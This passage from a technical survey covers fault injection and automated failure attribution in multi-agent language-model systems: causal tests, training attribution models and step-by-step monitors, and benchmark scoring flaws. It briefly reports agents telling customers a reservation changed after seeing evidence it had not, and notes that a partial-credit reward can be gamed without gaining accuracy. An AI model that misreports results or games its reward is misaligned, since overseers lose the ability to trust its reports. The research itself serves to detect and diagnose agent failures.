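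They picked 47 failed runs from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts. For each run, they rebuilt the state at regular intervals and started eight continuations from each point. Where the success rate fell sharply from one point to the next, they tested the steps in between and ran up to 32 continuations on either side of the largest drop. This took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per failed run.

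In one run, the agent had to fix the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library matplotlib. After step 5, it still succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6, it decided that the problem must be in a different class and searched for that class's file. The search looked harmless, but none of the 32 continuations after it succeeded. Three of the four main language-model judges placed the first mistake at step 17, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full. Across the 47 runs, the researchers tested 95 of the steps that judges had labelled, and the chance of success didn't drop at 64 of them.

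The same method could determine whether a second error caused the failure. If the chance of success recovers once the analyst has the right file and falls again when the analyst leaves out the South, the later error was the cause.

Small samples can still give unreliable success rates. When Shen and colleagues repeated a set of eight continuations from the same point, the success rate was usually the same, but once it differed by 38 percentage points. In simulations, even the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop in success rate only 28% of the time. In many natural failures, the chance of success falls gradually, so there may be no single step to find. An experimenter who injected the error has an easier job because there is only one step to test. Sixteen continuations, eight clean and eight corrupted, give a rough answer.

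The step limit can also affect the result. In this study, 31% of the continuations ran out of steps. An agent that notices an injected error may fail only because it runs out of steps before repairing the error, and would recover with a higher limit.

### Faults in solved coding runs

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made a larger set of injections in a supporting study for *VERSE*, a system that improves the prompts and tools of coding agents. They took 297 runs in which an agent had solved a real software issue and injected 3,868 faults of 15 kinds. Of these injections, 35.7% turned a success into a failure. The rate was between 44% and 50% for faults in tool calls, logic and edits, and 6.7% for faults in the agent's context. The rate for individual kinds of fault ranged from 0.4% for truncating the context to 99.2% for duplicating a loop of retries.

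The only explicit control was to replay each unmodified run once and check that it still solved the task. For any single run, $p_0$ could still be as high as 0.95. The replays with truncated contexts happen to be a better control, because they rarely failed, and they would have failed often if replays often failed by chance. Unless truncating the context somehow helped, the average $p_0$ must therefore be close to zero, and the faults probably caused nearly all of the failures in the study.

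The replay method probably explains this stability. Wang and colleagues rerun the recorded commands and, by their account, let the agent act freely only after the last one. This removes most of the agent's randomness, but also most of its opportunities to recover. A live agent might notice a broken edit and redo it, but the replay continues with the recorded commands. The 35.7% therefore measures how often a recorded solution depends on the altered step, and live agents might fail less often.

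In 780 further cases, they injected two faults into the same run. Together, the two faults caused a failure 81.0% of the time, more than either did alone. Finding out whether one fault was enough to cause such a failure requires a separate run with each.

### Wrong tool arguments beside clean runs

Gurram compared each corrupted run of a live agent with a clean run of the same task by the same model. In the corrupted runs, a program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The tools were simulations, so Gurram could compute the right result and check the agent's answer against it. The 1,085 pairs cover seven models, all now old.

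| | Clean runs that failed | Corrupted runs that failed | Failures due to the fault, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% | 30% |
| 376 pairs in which the corrupted run's tool calls all worked | 26.3% | 71.0% | 63% |

The last column applies the formula above to Gurram's failure rates. If someone labelled the injected argument as the cause of every failed run in the corrupted group, up to 70% of the labels could be wrong. Some would certainly be wrong, because Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 corrupted runs, so those runs had no argument to replace and the fault never entered them.

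A dataset builder would do better to start from the 516 clean runs that succeeded. With the fault, 286 of the same tasks failed. In 47 other pairs, the clean run failed and the corrupted one succeeded. A wrong city rarely helps, so most of these 47 are probably due to chance. Chance must also have caused some of the 286 failures, probably at least 47, because the fault lowers the success rate and so makes lucky successes rarer. By this estimate, roughly one in six of the failure labels would be doubtful, even though every task had succeeded without the fault.

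The 286 failures also show how hard it is to recognise a second error. In 157, the agent never made the call with the right argument, and in 152 of those its own argument had been correct before the interception. These fit the label well. Of the rest, 48 ended with the task incomplete, 39 with a refusal and 27 with a made-up result. A refusal could follow directly from the fault, for instance if the tool couldn't find the wrong patient, or it could be unrelated. Several clean runs per task would help tell the two apart.

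The comparison also depends on a reliable outcome check. When three language models judged the same pairs by majority vote, the difference between clean and corrupted runs shrank from 22.0 percentage points to 2.5. The judges had only a task description to check the answers against, and they marked most answers wrong in both groups. A poor outcome check can therefore make a harmful fault look almost harmless, or cause a successful run to be labelled as a failure.

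### What the agent had seen

Showing that a fault caused a failure doesn't show that the agent ignored evidence of the fault. Gurram cites *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which questions what fault-injection tests can establish about this. In one of its tests, an agent asks a tool to change an airline reservation. The tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation before telling the customer that the change went through.

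The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101, it had already seen the unchanged reservation. In another 27 it saw the reservation afterwards, and in 57 it never saw it. All 101 runs show that the false report influenced the agent, but only the 17 support the stronger claim that the agent relied on it despite contrary evidence.

GPT-5.6 Luna always reread the reservation before using the report, and relied on the false report in one of 29 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread the reservation and relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which agents relied on the false report rose from 76 to 115 out of 115. In one run, the same fault can therefore test whether an agent looks for evidence, and in another, whether it responds to evidence.

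How much an agent is to blame depends partly on whether it saw the evidence. An agent that reports success after seeing the unchanged reservation has clearly made a mistake, while one that trusts a tool's confirmation may have been careless, but only if checking was part of its job. He and colleagues included only cases in which the agent could have checked in time, so the 57 agents that never saw the evidence could have looked for it. Without this safeguard, a dataset might include labels that blame agents for errors they could not have discovered.

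### What the label asserts

Suppose the experimenter adds a line to the searcher's prompt saying that the 2023 file holds the current figures. The searcher follows it, and the final answer is "North". Every clean continuation succeeds and every corrupted one fails, so the causal test leaves little doubt that the corrupted prompt caused the failure. The label attributes the failure to the searcher, even though it followed its instructions. If anyone is to blame, it is the experimenter, who wrote the line.

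A label produced by fault injection records where the experimenter intervened. If clean continuations support it, the label also indicates that the intervention probably made the run fail. It doesn't show who deserves blame, even when the experimenter replaced an agent's output, because the agent's own answer may have been right.

"Searcher" is still a useful answer for a developer who wants to repair the system, because the misleading line is in the searcher's prompt. It is less useful for deciding which agent needs a better model, because a better model might follow the bad instruction more closely, as GPT-5 did in Jia and colleagues' test of blind trust.

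When a prompt is corrupted, someone also has to check that the agent made the planned error. The searcher might ignore the misleading line and open the right file, and the analyst might then leave out the South. A label taken from the injection plan, as in Aegis, would still name the searcher, so it would be wrong even about which agent made a mistake.

A dataset could avoid much of this confusion by recording several facts separately. For the sales run with the corrupted prompt, they would be:

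| Event | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| The experimenter intervened | The searcher's prompt, before the run |
| An agent first took a wrong action | The searcher, step 2 |
| An agent first used the wrong figures | The analyst, step 8 |
| Contrary evidence first appeared | The 2023 dates, step 11 |
| An agent relied on the figures after that | The planner, step 12 |

The analyst had not seen the dates when it added up the sales at step 8, but the planner could have seen them before it answered. A researcher who thinks the planner should have checked the dates can use these entries to assign the blame differently without rerunning the agents.

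## Training a model to attribute failures

An attribution model can only learn to give the kind of answer its labels contain. A model trained on labels such as (searcher, 2) learns to name an agent and a step, while one trained on Aegis learns to name agents and kinds of error.

Three teams fine-tuned language models on their own datasets: Kong and colleagues on Aegis; Zhang, Wang and colleagues on TracerTraj; and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues on AFTraj-2K. Two other teams trained much smaller networks, *StepFinder* and AFANet, which score each step or agent instead of writing an answer. Li, Bei and colleagues (2026) trained AFANet on Aegis in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*.

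| Model | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis models (7 to 14 billion parameters) | The whole log | Faulty agents and their errors |
| AgenTracer-8B | The whole log, with or without the reference answer | One agent and one step |
| AgentForesight-7B | The log up to the current step | "Continue", or an alarm with an agent and a step |
| StepFinder | The whole log | One step |
| AFANet | The whole log | Faulty agents and their errors |

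A model that is given the correct answer to a task can look for the step that led the agents away from it. Someone debugging a benchmark run has this answer, but a company asking a new question doesn't, so scores measured without it are more relevant in practice. Providing the answer also doesn't always help. On maths failures from TracerTraj, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly named the agent at fault 46.0% of the time with the answer and 50.8% without it, a difference of about three runs.

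### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer shows a model many inputs with the desired output for each, and adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more likely. If $x$ is the input and $o$ the desired output, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,o)} \log p_\theta(o \mid x),$$

where $p_\theta(o \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $o$. In Aegis, $x$ contains instructions, definitions of the 14 failure modes and the full log. The output $o$ is a short structured list of the faulty agents and their errors, taken directly from the injection record.

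Supervised fine-tuning on injection records teaches a model to go straight from the log to the answer, because the records don't explain how a reader could have found the error. Kong and colleagues therefore didn't use it on the version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it answers.

They tested their models on Aegis-Bench, a held-out set of 600 injected failures, with 100 from each of six collections of tasks. Because a run can have several faulty agents, they measured F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the labelled items that it finds):

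$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The table gives micro-F1, which pools the answers from all the runs before calculating the score. An agent-error pair counts as right only if the model names both the agent and that agent's error.

| Model | Agents | Kinds of error | Agent-error pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 35.8 | 20.2 | 5.5 |
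| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised fine-tuning | 76.5 | 27.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 21.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.7 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| o3 | 40.3 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.5 | 20.7 | 7.4 |

The last four are general models from 2025, so the table doesn't show how a fine-tuned model compares with the best judges of late 2026.

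Fine-tuning more than doubled the score for agents, but the score for pairs stayed low. Only about one in five of the pairs the model named was right. People seem to do better at naming the error. Three experts classified the root-cause error in 100 of the test runs without seeing the labels. They agreed with the labels (kappa 0.81) almost as much as with one another (0.85), though it isn't clear how they chose a single root cause in runs with several injected errors.

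There are also reasons to doubt the 76.5. Kong and colleagues report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 55.4% for the same model, which would give an F1 of 69.4. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model again, using the original prompts and evaluation scripts, and it reached only 41.0. Their score for the untrained model was 36.7, close to the original 35.8, so the discrepancy probably comes from the training rather than the evaluation.

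The benchmark also needs a better baseline. Kong and colleagues' random baseline scores 4.5 for agents, which is implausibly low for a guess among the three to five agents in a run. A more useful baseline would label every agent faulty. The average numbers of corrupted agents in five of the Aegis frameworks imply that about 73% of the agents in those frameworks were faulty, so this baseline would score about 84, more than any trained model. But the same averages imply that an agent picked at random from the log would be faulty 73% of the time, while only 46% of the agents GPT-4.1 named were actually faulty. Either the averages or the scoring must therefore work differently from how they are described.

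### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward function scores them against the label. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can write out its reasoning before answering, and the trainer doesn't need to supply examples of good reasoning for it to copy.

All three teams used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each log, the model writes a group of answers, eight in the case of AgenTracer-8B. Answer $k$, with reward $R_k$, gets the advantage

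$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and the training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If all eight answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that log.

This would happen often if only an exact answer earned a reward. AgenTracer-8B started as Qwen3-8B, which found the right step in about 1% of held-out coding failures. At that rate, more than nine out of ten groups would contain no right answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore give partial credit. For a guessed agent $\hat{i}$ and step $\hat{t}$, with the label $(i^*, t^*)$, the reward is

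$$R = F \left[ \lambda \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{t} - t^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{1}(\hat{i} = i^*) \right].$$

$F$ is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. The exponential term is a Gaussian that falls as the guessed step moves away from the labelled step, and the last term is 1 only if the agent is right. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the width $\sigma$ is 1. A guess that is one step off gets $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ for the step, so its total is about 0.80 with the right agent and 0.30 with the wrong one.

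Suppose that, in the sales run, the analyst also acts at step 3. The possible guesses would then earn the following rewards.

| Guess | Credit for the step | Credit for the agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, step 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Searcher, step 3 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Searcher, step 6 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Analyst, step 3 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Analyst, step 6 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

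The reward formula scores the agent and the step separately, so the answer "Searcher, step 6" gets half the reward although the searcher did nothing at step 6.

The Gaussian term can also reward a guess that is certain to be wrong. If a model assigns steps 4 and 6 a 50% chance each of being the labelled step, choosing either gives an average step reward of 0.57, while choosing step 5 gives 0.61. A model can therefore increase its reward without improving its exact accuracy, though only when the candidate steps are close together.

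Zhang, Wang and colleagues held out a tenth of TracerTraj for testing. The table shows step-level accuracy when models are not given the reference answer. All the comparison models date from 2025. The test runs, like the rest of TracerTraj, include both injected and natural failures, so the scores don't measure accuracy on injected failures alone.

| Model | Coding | Maths | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
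| AgenTracer-8B | 18.9% | 57.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.0% | 46.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 14.2% | 22.2% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.0% | 26.6% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.2% | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1.2% | 13.0% | 15.3% |

AgenTracer-8B does best in all three domains and greatly improves on its base model, but it fails to identify the step that caused the failure in four out of five coding failures. On general tasks, its lead in identifying the responsible agent is small (50.6% against 49.1% for Claude Sonnet 4), and it falls slightly behind Claude when both are given the reference answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the injected errors but did poorly at finding them, which suggests that writing an error is much easier than finding one.

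The maths comparison may not be quite even, because AgenTracer-8B's percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 59, while most of the others correspond to whole numbers out of 63. If four runs are missing and we count them as wrong, AgenTracer-8B's step-level accuracy falls to 54%, which is still the highest.

Aegis needs a different reward because its labels can contain several agents and errors. Suppose a run is labelled with the agent "searcher" and the error "disobeyed the task specification". Kong and colleagues give full credit for that pair, and partial credit for naming the searcher with a different error or that error with a different agent. An answer that names neither the searcher nor that error loses points. Each agent and each kind of error can earn partial credit only once, and they deduct points for duplicates and very long lists, so a model can't gain credit by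 repeating itself or listing every combination. They divide the total by the highest possible score so that runs with many errors don't dominate the training.

On Aegis-Bench, reinforcement learning helped much less than supervised fine-tuning (49.7 against 76.5 for agents). The comparison is confounded because supervised fine-tuning updated all the model's weights, while reinforcement learning updated only a small set of added weights. Reinforcement learning was also slow. In Li and colleagues' repetition, supervised fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model took 8.8 hours, and adding reinforcement learning brought the total to more than 74 hours.

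Reinforcement learning made the models better at using written reasoning. When Kong and colleagues asked untrained open models to reason before answering, the models' scores fell, often because the reasoning broke the required output format. After training, the same request raised their scores.

### Comparing successful and corrupted runs

Each injected failure comes with the successful run it started from. Contrastive learning can use these pairs to teach a model which differences matter. The model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training moves some embeddings closer together and others further apart.

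Kong and colleagues tried this with a small text encoder of about 23 million parameters. Their method, Disentangled Contrastive Learning, picks out the three turns of a failed run that seem most relevant. It moves the embedding of each towards embeddings that represent the correct agent and the correct kind of error, and away from those of other agents and errors. For a turn with embedding $h_t$, the loss is

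$$-\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_t, h_p)/\kappa)}{\sum_{a \in A} \exp(\text{sim}(h_t, h_a)/\kappa)},$$

where $P$ is the set of embeddings to move towards, $A$ is the set of all embeddings in the comparison, sim measures similarity, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the closest embeddings count.

$P$ also includes the matching turn from the successful run. In the sales example, this would move "open the 2023 file" towards "open the 2024 file", although the model needs to detect the difference between them. Pushing the two apart would seem more natural.

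The model scored 22.9 for agents on Aegis-Bench, well below the untrained Qwen2.5-14B. Its score for pairs was 8.3, slightly above o3's 7.9, despite its small size. The score for pairs fell to 2.9 without a training rule that penalises the model for assigning a higher probability to "the searcher disobeyed the task" than to "the searcher made an error".

### Raising an alarm during a run

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a monitor, AgentForesight-7B, on AFTraj-2K. After each step, it decides whether to let the agents continue, without access to the run's outcome.

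The first stage of training uses two shortened logs from each failure, one that stops just before the labelled error and one that stops just after it. In the sales run, the model should answer "continue" after step 1 and raise an alarm naming the searcher and step 2 after step 2. The two logs differ by a single turn, so the model has to base its decision on that turn.

To obtain examples of right and wrong responses, the team had the untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, respond to the shortened logs several times. For a log $x$, a right response $v^*$ and a wrong response $v$, the training minimises

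$$-\log S\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(v^* \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v^* \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model. $S$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the right response becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

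The second stage uses GRPO with a reward similar to AgenTracer-8B's, and adds successful runs. The model gets 1 point for recognising a safe log and up to 1 point for a correct alarm, depending on the step and agent it names. It loses 1 point for a false alarm or a missed error.

This training assumes that an error is recognisable as soon as it happens. If the searcher opens a file with "2023" in its name, the monitor has enough evidence at step 2. But if the year first appears in the rows printed at step 11, the monitor could only respond correctly at step 2 by guessing, and training on such cases would teach it to raise alarms without evidence. An experimenter can avoid this by checking when each injected error first becomes visible.

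The team held out 163 failures and 169 successful runs. Their main measure, Exact-F1, counts an alarm as correct only if it names the exact step.

| Model | Maths | Coding | General tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 77.4 | 78.9 | 48.7 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3 | 49.3 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5 | 19.4 | 26.1 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.4 | 10.8 | 40.7 | 27.4 |
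| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 10.4 | 38.2 | 14.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash date from 2025, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2026. AgentForesight-7B's lead is larger on coding and maths tasks, where all or most of the failures are injected, than on general tasks, where most are natural. The coding and maths errors also come from lists of only three or four kinds, which probably makes them easier to learn.

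Most of AgentForesight-7B's overall lead comes from avoiding false alarms. It found the exact step in 97 of the 163 failures, only nine more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it raised false alarms on just four successful runs, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 73. In the remaining failures, AgentForesight-7B named the wrong step 28 times, usually one next to the right step, and raised no alarm 38 times. The Exact-F1 formula in *AgentForesight* leaves out false alarms on successful runs, but the published scores can only be reproduced by including them.

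The first stage of training alone raised Exact-F1 from 21.1 to 35.6, the second alone raised it to 50.4, and both together raised it to 66.4. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that training in a single stage makes the model call every log safe, but the second stage improved the score even without the first. On its own, though, the second stage was weak on general tasks, where the model scored only 19.0.

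A monitor also has to be fast, because it runs after every step. On a single H200 data-centre graphics chip, AgentForesight-7B took about one second per call, or roughly 12 seconds for a run of average length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly 26 seconds per call and cost about $3 per thousand calls.

### Small models that don't write answers

StepFinder uses a language model only to turn the text of each step, and the name of its agent, into embeddings. A small recurrent network then reads the sequence forwards and backwards, so that its representation of step 2 can reflect what happens at step 11. An attention layer compares every step with every other, with extra weight on steps by the same or similar agents. Finally, StepFinder gives each step a score,

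$$\text{score}_t = \ell_t + w_1 \Delta_t - w_2\, \frac{t}{T},$$

and names the step with the highest one. The network computes $\ell_t$ from the content of the step, $\Delta_t$ measures how abruptly the log changes there, and $T$ is the number of the last step. The last term favours early steps. With $w_2 = 0.4$, the value that StepFinder uses for short logs, step 2 of the sales run gets a head start of 0.13 over the crash at step 6.

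The preference for early steps could help on one dataset and hurt on another, depending on where errors occur. In AFTraj-2K, errors in general tasks tend to come early, but coding errors mostly fall in the second half of the log. When experimenters inject failures, their choice of steps partly determines the errors' positions.

StepFinder runs on one consumer graphics card. It takes 0.61 seconds for a short log, compared with 2.92 seconds when GPT-4o reads the whole log at once. For long logs, the difference is much smaller (3.56 against 3.92 seconds), because creating the embeddings takes most of the time. Its published accuracy scores are all for natural failures.

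AFANet represents a log as a graph in which each turn is a node. Links connect consecutive turns and turns by the same agent, so the analyst's steps 6, 7, 8 and 11 would all be connected. For each turn, AFANet records an embedding, some simple statistics, and measures of how much the wording differs from the previous turn, the agent's other turns and the other agents' turns. A graph neural network then passes information between linked turns in two rounds. AFANet combines the results for each agent and estimates whether that agent is faulty and, if so, which error it made.

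It has only 65,000 trainable parameters, and Li and colleagues trained it in 1.1 hours on an older graphics card. Preparing the graphs for the whole dataset took about 80 seconds, after which it processed the Aegis test set in just over a second. A fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters took six minutes on the same test set.

AFANet scored 74.2 for agents and 17.4 for pairs on Aegis-Bench, about the same as Kong and colleagues' published results for their best model. The graph contributed little. Without any links, the score for agents fell only to 71.3, and the score for pairs rose to 18.5. Without the sentence embeddings, AFANet still scored 73.6 for agents using wording differences and simple statistics. AFANet can't check a calculation or a date, yet it roughly matches the best published result, which suggests that cues account for much of the performance on this benchmark.

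### Keeping training and test tasks apart

An experimenter can make many failures from one task, and those failures may share most of their text. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, a model may recognise the task and repeat a memorised answer, such as "South". Its score would then overstate how well it diagnoses new failures.

Aegis probably has failures from the same programming problem in both its training and test sets. It contains 1,497 failures from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so there are about nine failures per problem. Kong and colleagues describe a random split, with no step that keeps failures from the same problem together. About three quarters of the data went into training, so nearly every HumanEval problem in the test set would also have appeared in the training set.

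Zhang, Zhu and colleagues keep each successful run and the failures made from it on the same side of the split. This prevents the most direct overlap, but two separate runs of the same task could still fall on opposite sides. *StepFinder* separates the data by task, which is safer. Testing whether a model can diagnose an unfamiliar system also requires holding out all runs from at least one framework.

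### When to stop training

Trainers usually stop when scores on a separate validation set no longer improve. Li and colleagues, for example, stopped after ten passes through the data without improvement. But if the validation set contains only injected failures, its scores can't show when a model starts to get worse on natural ones.

Kong and colleagues ran into this problem when scores on Aegis-Bench kept rising with more supervised fine-tuning, while scores on Who&When peaked after two passes and then declined. They kept the model from the second pass. They therefore used Who&When both to choose the model and to test it, so its score there may be slightly too high. Reserving a small set of natural failures for deciding when to stop training would avoid this.

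### Whether to include successful runs

AgenTracer-8B and StepFinder learn only from failed runs. This suits a developer who already knows that a run failed, but neither model learns to report that nothing went wrong. Given a successful run, they would probably still identify a step as the cause of failure.

A monitor needs successful runs in its training data, and its usefulness depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms on such runs. AFTraj-2K contains about as many successes as failures, but a system in regular use may fail much less often. If one run in ten failed, then at the rates measured on the held-out data, AgentForesight-7B would raise about ten alarms per hundred runs, eight of them for real failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would detect nine of the ten failures but also raise 39 false alarms.

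## Testing attribution methods on injected failures

Models trained on Aegis, TracerTraj and AFTraj-2K were each tested on held-out failures from the same dataset. The failures, labels and measures differ between datasets, so the scores can't show which model is best. A shared benchmark makes methods comparable, and fault injection makes it possible to build a large one.

Small test sets give imprecise scores. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current judges on Who&When. On the hand-crafted part, where the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 28, Claude Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 10. This difference is too small to show that the older model is better. A result of 10 out of 28 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 21% and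 54%. With 6,000 independent failures, the margin of error would be little more than one percentage point either way.

Injection also lets the experimenter choose the kind of error and where it occurs. A collection of natural failures contains only the mistakes the agents happened to make, so a rare kind may appear only once or twice.

Labels for injected failures also don't depend on annotators agreeing, because the experimenter at least has a record of where they intervened. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that natural failures often have several plausible attributions, and that language models have appeared to perform poorly at attribution largely because of limitations in the benchmarks.

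### How Who&When Pro makes its failures

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built *Who&When Pro*, the largest benchmark of this kind, because Who&When was small and covered only text. As with TracerTraj and Aegis, they start from successful runs and keep a corrupted run only if it fails. They replay everything before the chosen step exactly as recorded. At that step, they add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it commit a particular kind of error, then let the system continue.

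In the sales example, steps 0 and 1 would be the same as in the successful run, and at step 2 the searcher would receive an extra instruction to confuse the two years.

This design labels the error as precisely as rewriting an output does, because the instruction applies to only one step. As with a corrupted prompt, the text is more natural than a rewritten output because the agent writes the error itself. The wording can still reveal the injection, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* found in two of the benchmark's agent systems.

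Exact replay removes chance differences only before the error, so experimenters still need clean continuations to confirm that the injection caused the failure.

The benchmark has 12,326 failures on text, image and video tasks from 26 existing benchmarks. *ReCast* reports 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error, which the benchmark calls modes, but the benchmark's dataset card, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 modes.

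| Category | Error modes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Misidentifying something in an image; misjudging where it is |
| Reasoning | Hallucination; faulty reasoning; numerical error; misunderstanding the task |
| Planning | Ineffective plan; drifting from the goal |
| Action | Wrong tool parameter; wrong output format; stopping too early; repeating steps |
| Verification | Losing context; inadequate checking |
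| Coordination | Faulty delegation; failed communication; relying too much on other agents |

Most research so far uses the text part of Who&When Pro. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this part has 6,257 failures from eight frameworks, covers 14 of the modes, and averages about six log entries per run. More than half of the failures (3,276) come from one framework, smolagents. The official scoring treats smolagents and ALFAgent, a text-game player, as single agents, and together they supply 57% of the text failures. Who&When Pro is therefore a much larger test of finding the faulty step than of finding the faulty agent.

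### What to ask and what to show the judge

A method can be tested on whether it identifies the agent, the step, the failure mode or all three. The official scoring of Who&When Pro calls these Who, When, What and All, and an answer counts for All only if every part is right. Identifying the agent is a meaningful test only in runs with several agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 300 text failures for its tests, and only 89 of them came from such runs. A method can score lower on agents than on steps, even though the log shows which agent took each step, because the two scores come from different sets of runs.

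The tester also has to decide whether to give the judge the correct answer to the original task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that the published code for Who&When always supplies the answer, so anyone who runs it unchanged measures the easier version of the problem. Who&When Pro stores a reference answer with each task that has one, but some tasks, such as putting a phone on a desk in a text game, do not.

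Another choice is whether the judge reads the whole log at once or step by step. Like a live monitor, a judge that reads step by step has to decide before it sees later evidence. It also makes many more calls to the model, and each reply has to be in a format the scoring program recognises. The Who&When code records an error only if the judge's reply begins with a fixed phrase. When *Structural Baselines Matter* ran it with Qwen2.5-7B, the model often phrased its reply differently or flagged nothing, and the code counted both as finding no error. Step-level accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs was 4.0%, compared with the published figure of 25.5%.

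Some failures in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. Under the official rules, a prediction is correct on a question if it matches any accepted answer to it. Suppose a benchmark accepts both (searcher, 2) and (analyst, 11) for the sales run. If it checks agents and steps separately, the answer "searcher, step 11" passes both checks, even though the searcher did nothing at step 11. Scoring the agent and step as a pair avoids this.

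### How to score the answers

When each run has one label, exact accuracy is the share of runs in which the prediction matches it. For steps, some researchers also report accuracy within a tolerance of $k$ steps. If $\hat{t}_i$ is the predicted step in run $i$ and $T_i$ is the set of accepted steps, the prediction counts as correct when

$$\min_{t \in T_i} |\hat{t}_i - t| \le k.$$

Allowing a tolerance when scoring the predicted step can reveal near misses. Deng and colleagues found that when GLM-5.2 was given whole logs from Who&When, it named the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. A developer could probably find the error from an answer that close, and some of the near misses may come from miscounting the steps.

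The tolerance has to suit the length of the logs, though. In a log of seven steps, the middle step is never more than three steps from the error, so a method that always picks the middle step scores 100% with a tolerance of three. Deng and colleagues report scores of 87% to 95% at that tolerance on Who&When Pro's text runs, but many of these runs are only about seven steps long, so the scores are very weak evidence that the methods can locate errors.

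Rankings can also change with the tolerance. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeFA is more accurate than binary search when the predicted step must match exactly (76.3% against 68.3%), but less accurate when predictions within one step count as correct (80.0% against 83.7%).

Runs with several faulty agents need measures for sets. Let $Y_i$ be the set of agents labelled as faulty in run $i$, and $P_i$ the set that the method names. For these sets, the micro-F1 that Kong and colleagues report for Aegis is

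$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \frac{2 \sum_i |P_i \cap Y_i|}{\sum_i |P_i| + \sum_i |Y_i|}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, such as each agent name or error mode, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Exact-set accuracy is the share of runs in which $P_i = Y_i$, so a partly correct set gets no credit.

### Blaming everyone

In a hypothetical example, the planner, the searcher and the analyst have four failed runs. One method marks all three agents as at fault every time, and a judge tries to diagnose each run.

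| Run | Faulty agents | The judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher | Searcher |
| 2 | Analyst | Analyst |
| 3 | Searcher, analyst | Searcher |
| 4 | Planner, searcher | Analyst |

The labels mark six agents as faulty. A method that blames every agent names 12 and gets six right, so its micro-F1 is $2 \times 6 / (12 + 6) = 0.67$. The judge names four agents and gets three right, so its micro-F1 is $2 \times 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.60$.

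For macro-F1, blaming every agent scores 0.40 on the planner, 0.86 on the searcher and 0.67 on the analyst, while the judge scores 0, 0.80 and 0.50 respectively.

| Measure | Blaming everyone | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Exact-set accuracy | 0% | 50% |

Both F1 scores are higher for the method that blames every agent, which is useless to a developer. If a share $f$ of the agents is faulty, blaming every agent gives a micro-F1 of $2f/(1+f)$, which is already 0.5 when one agent in three is at fault.

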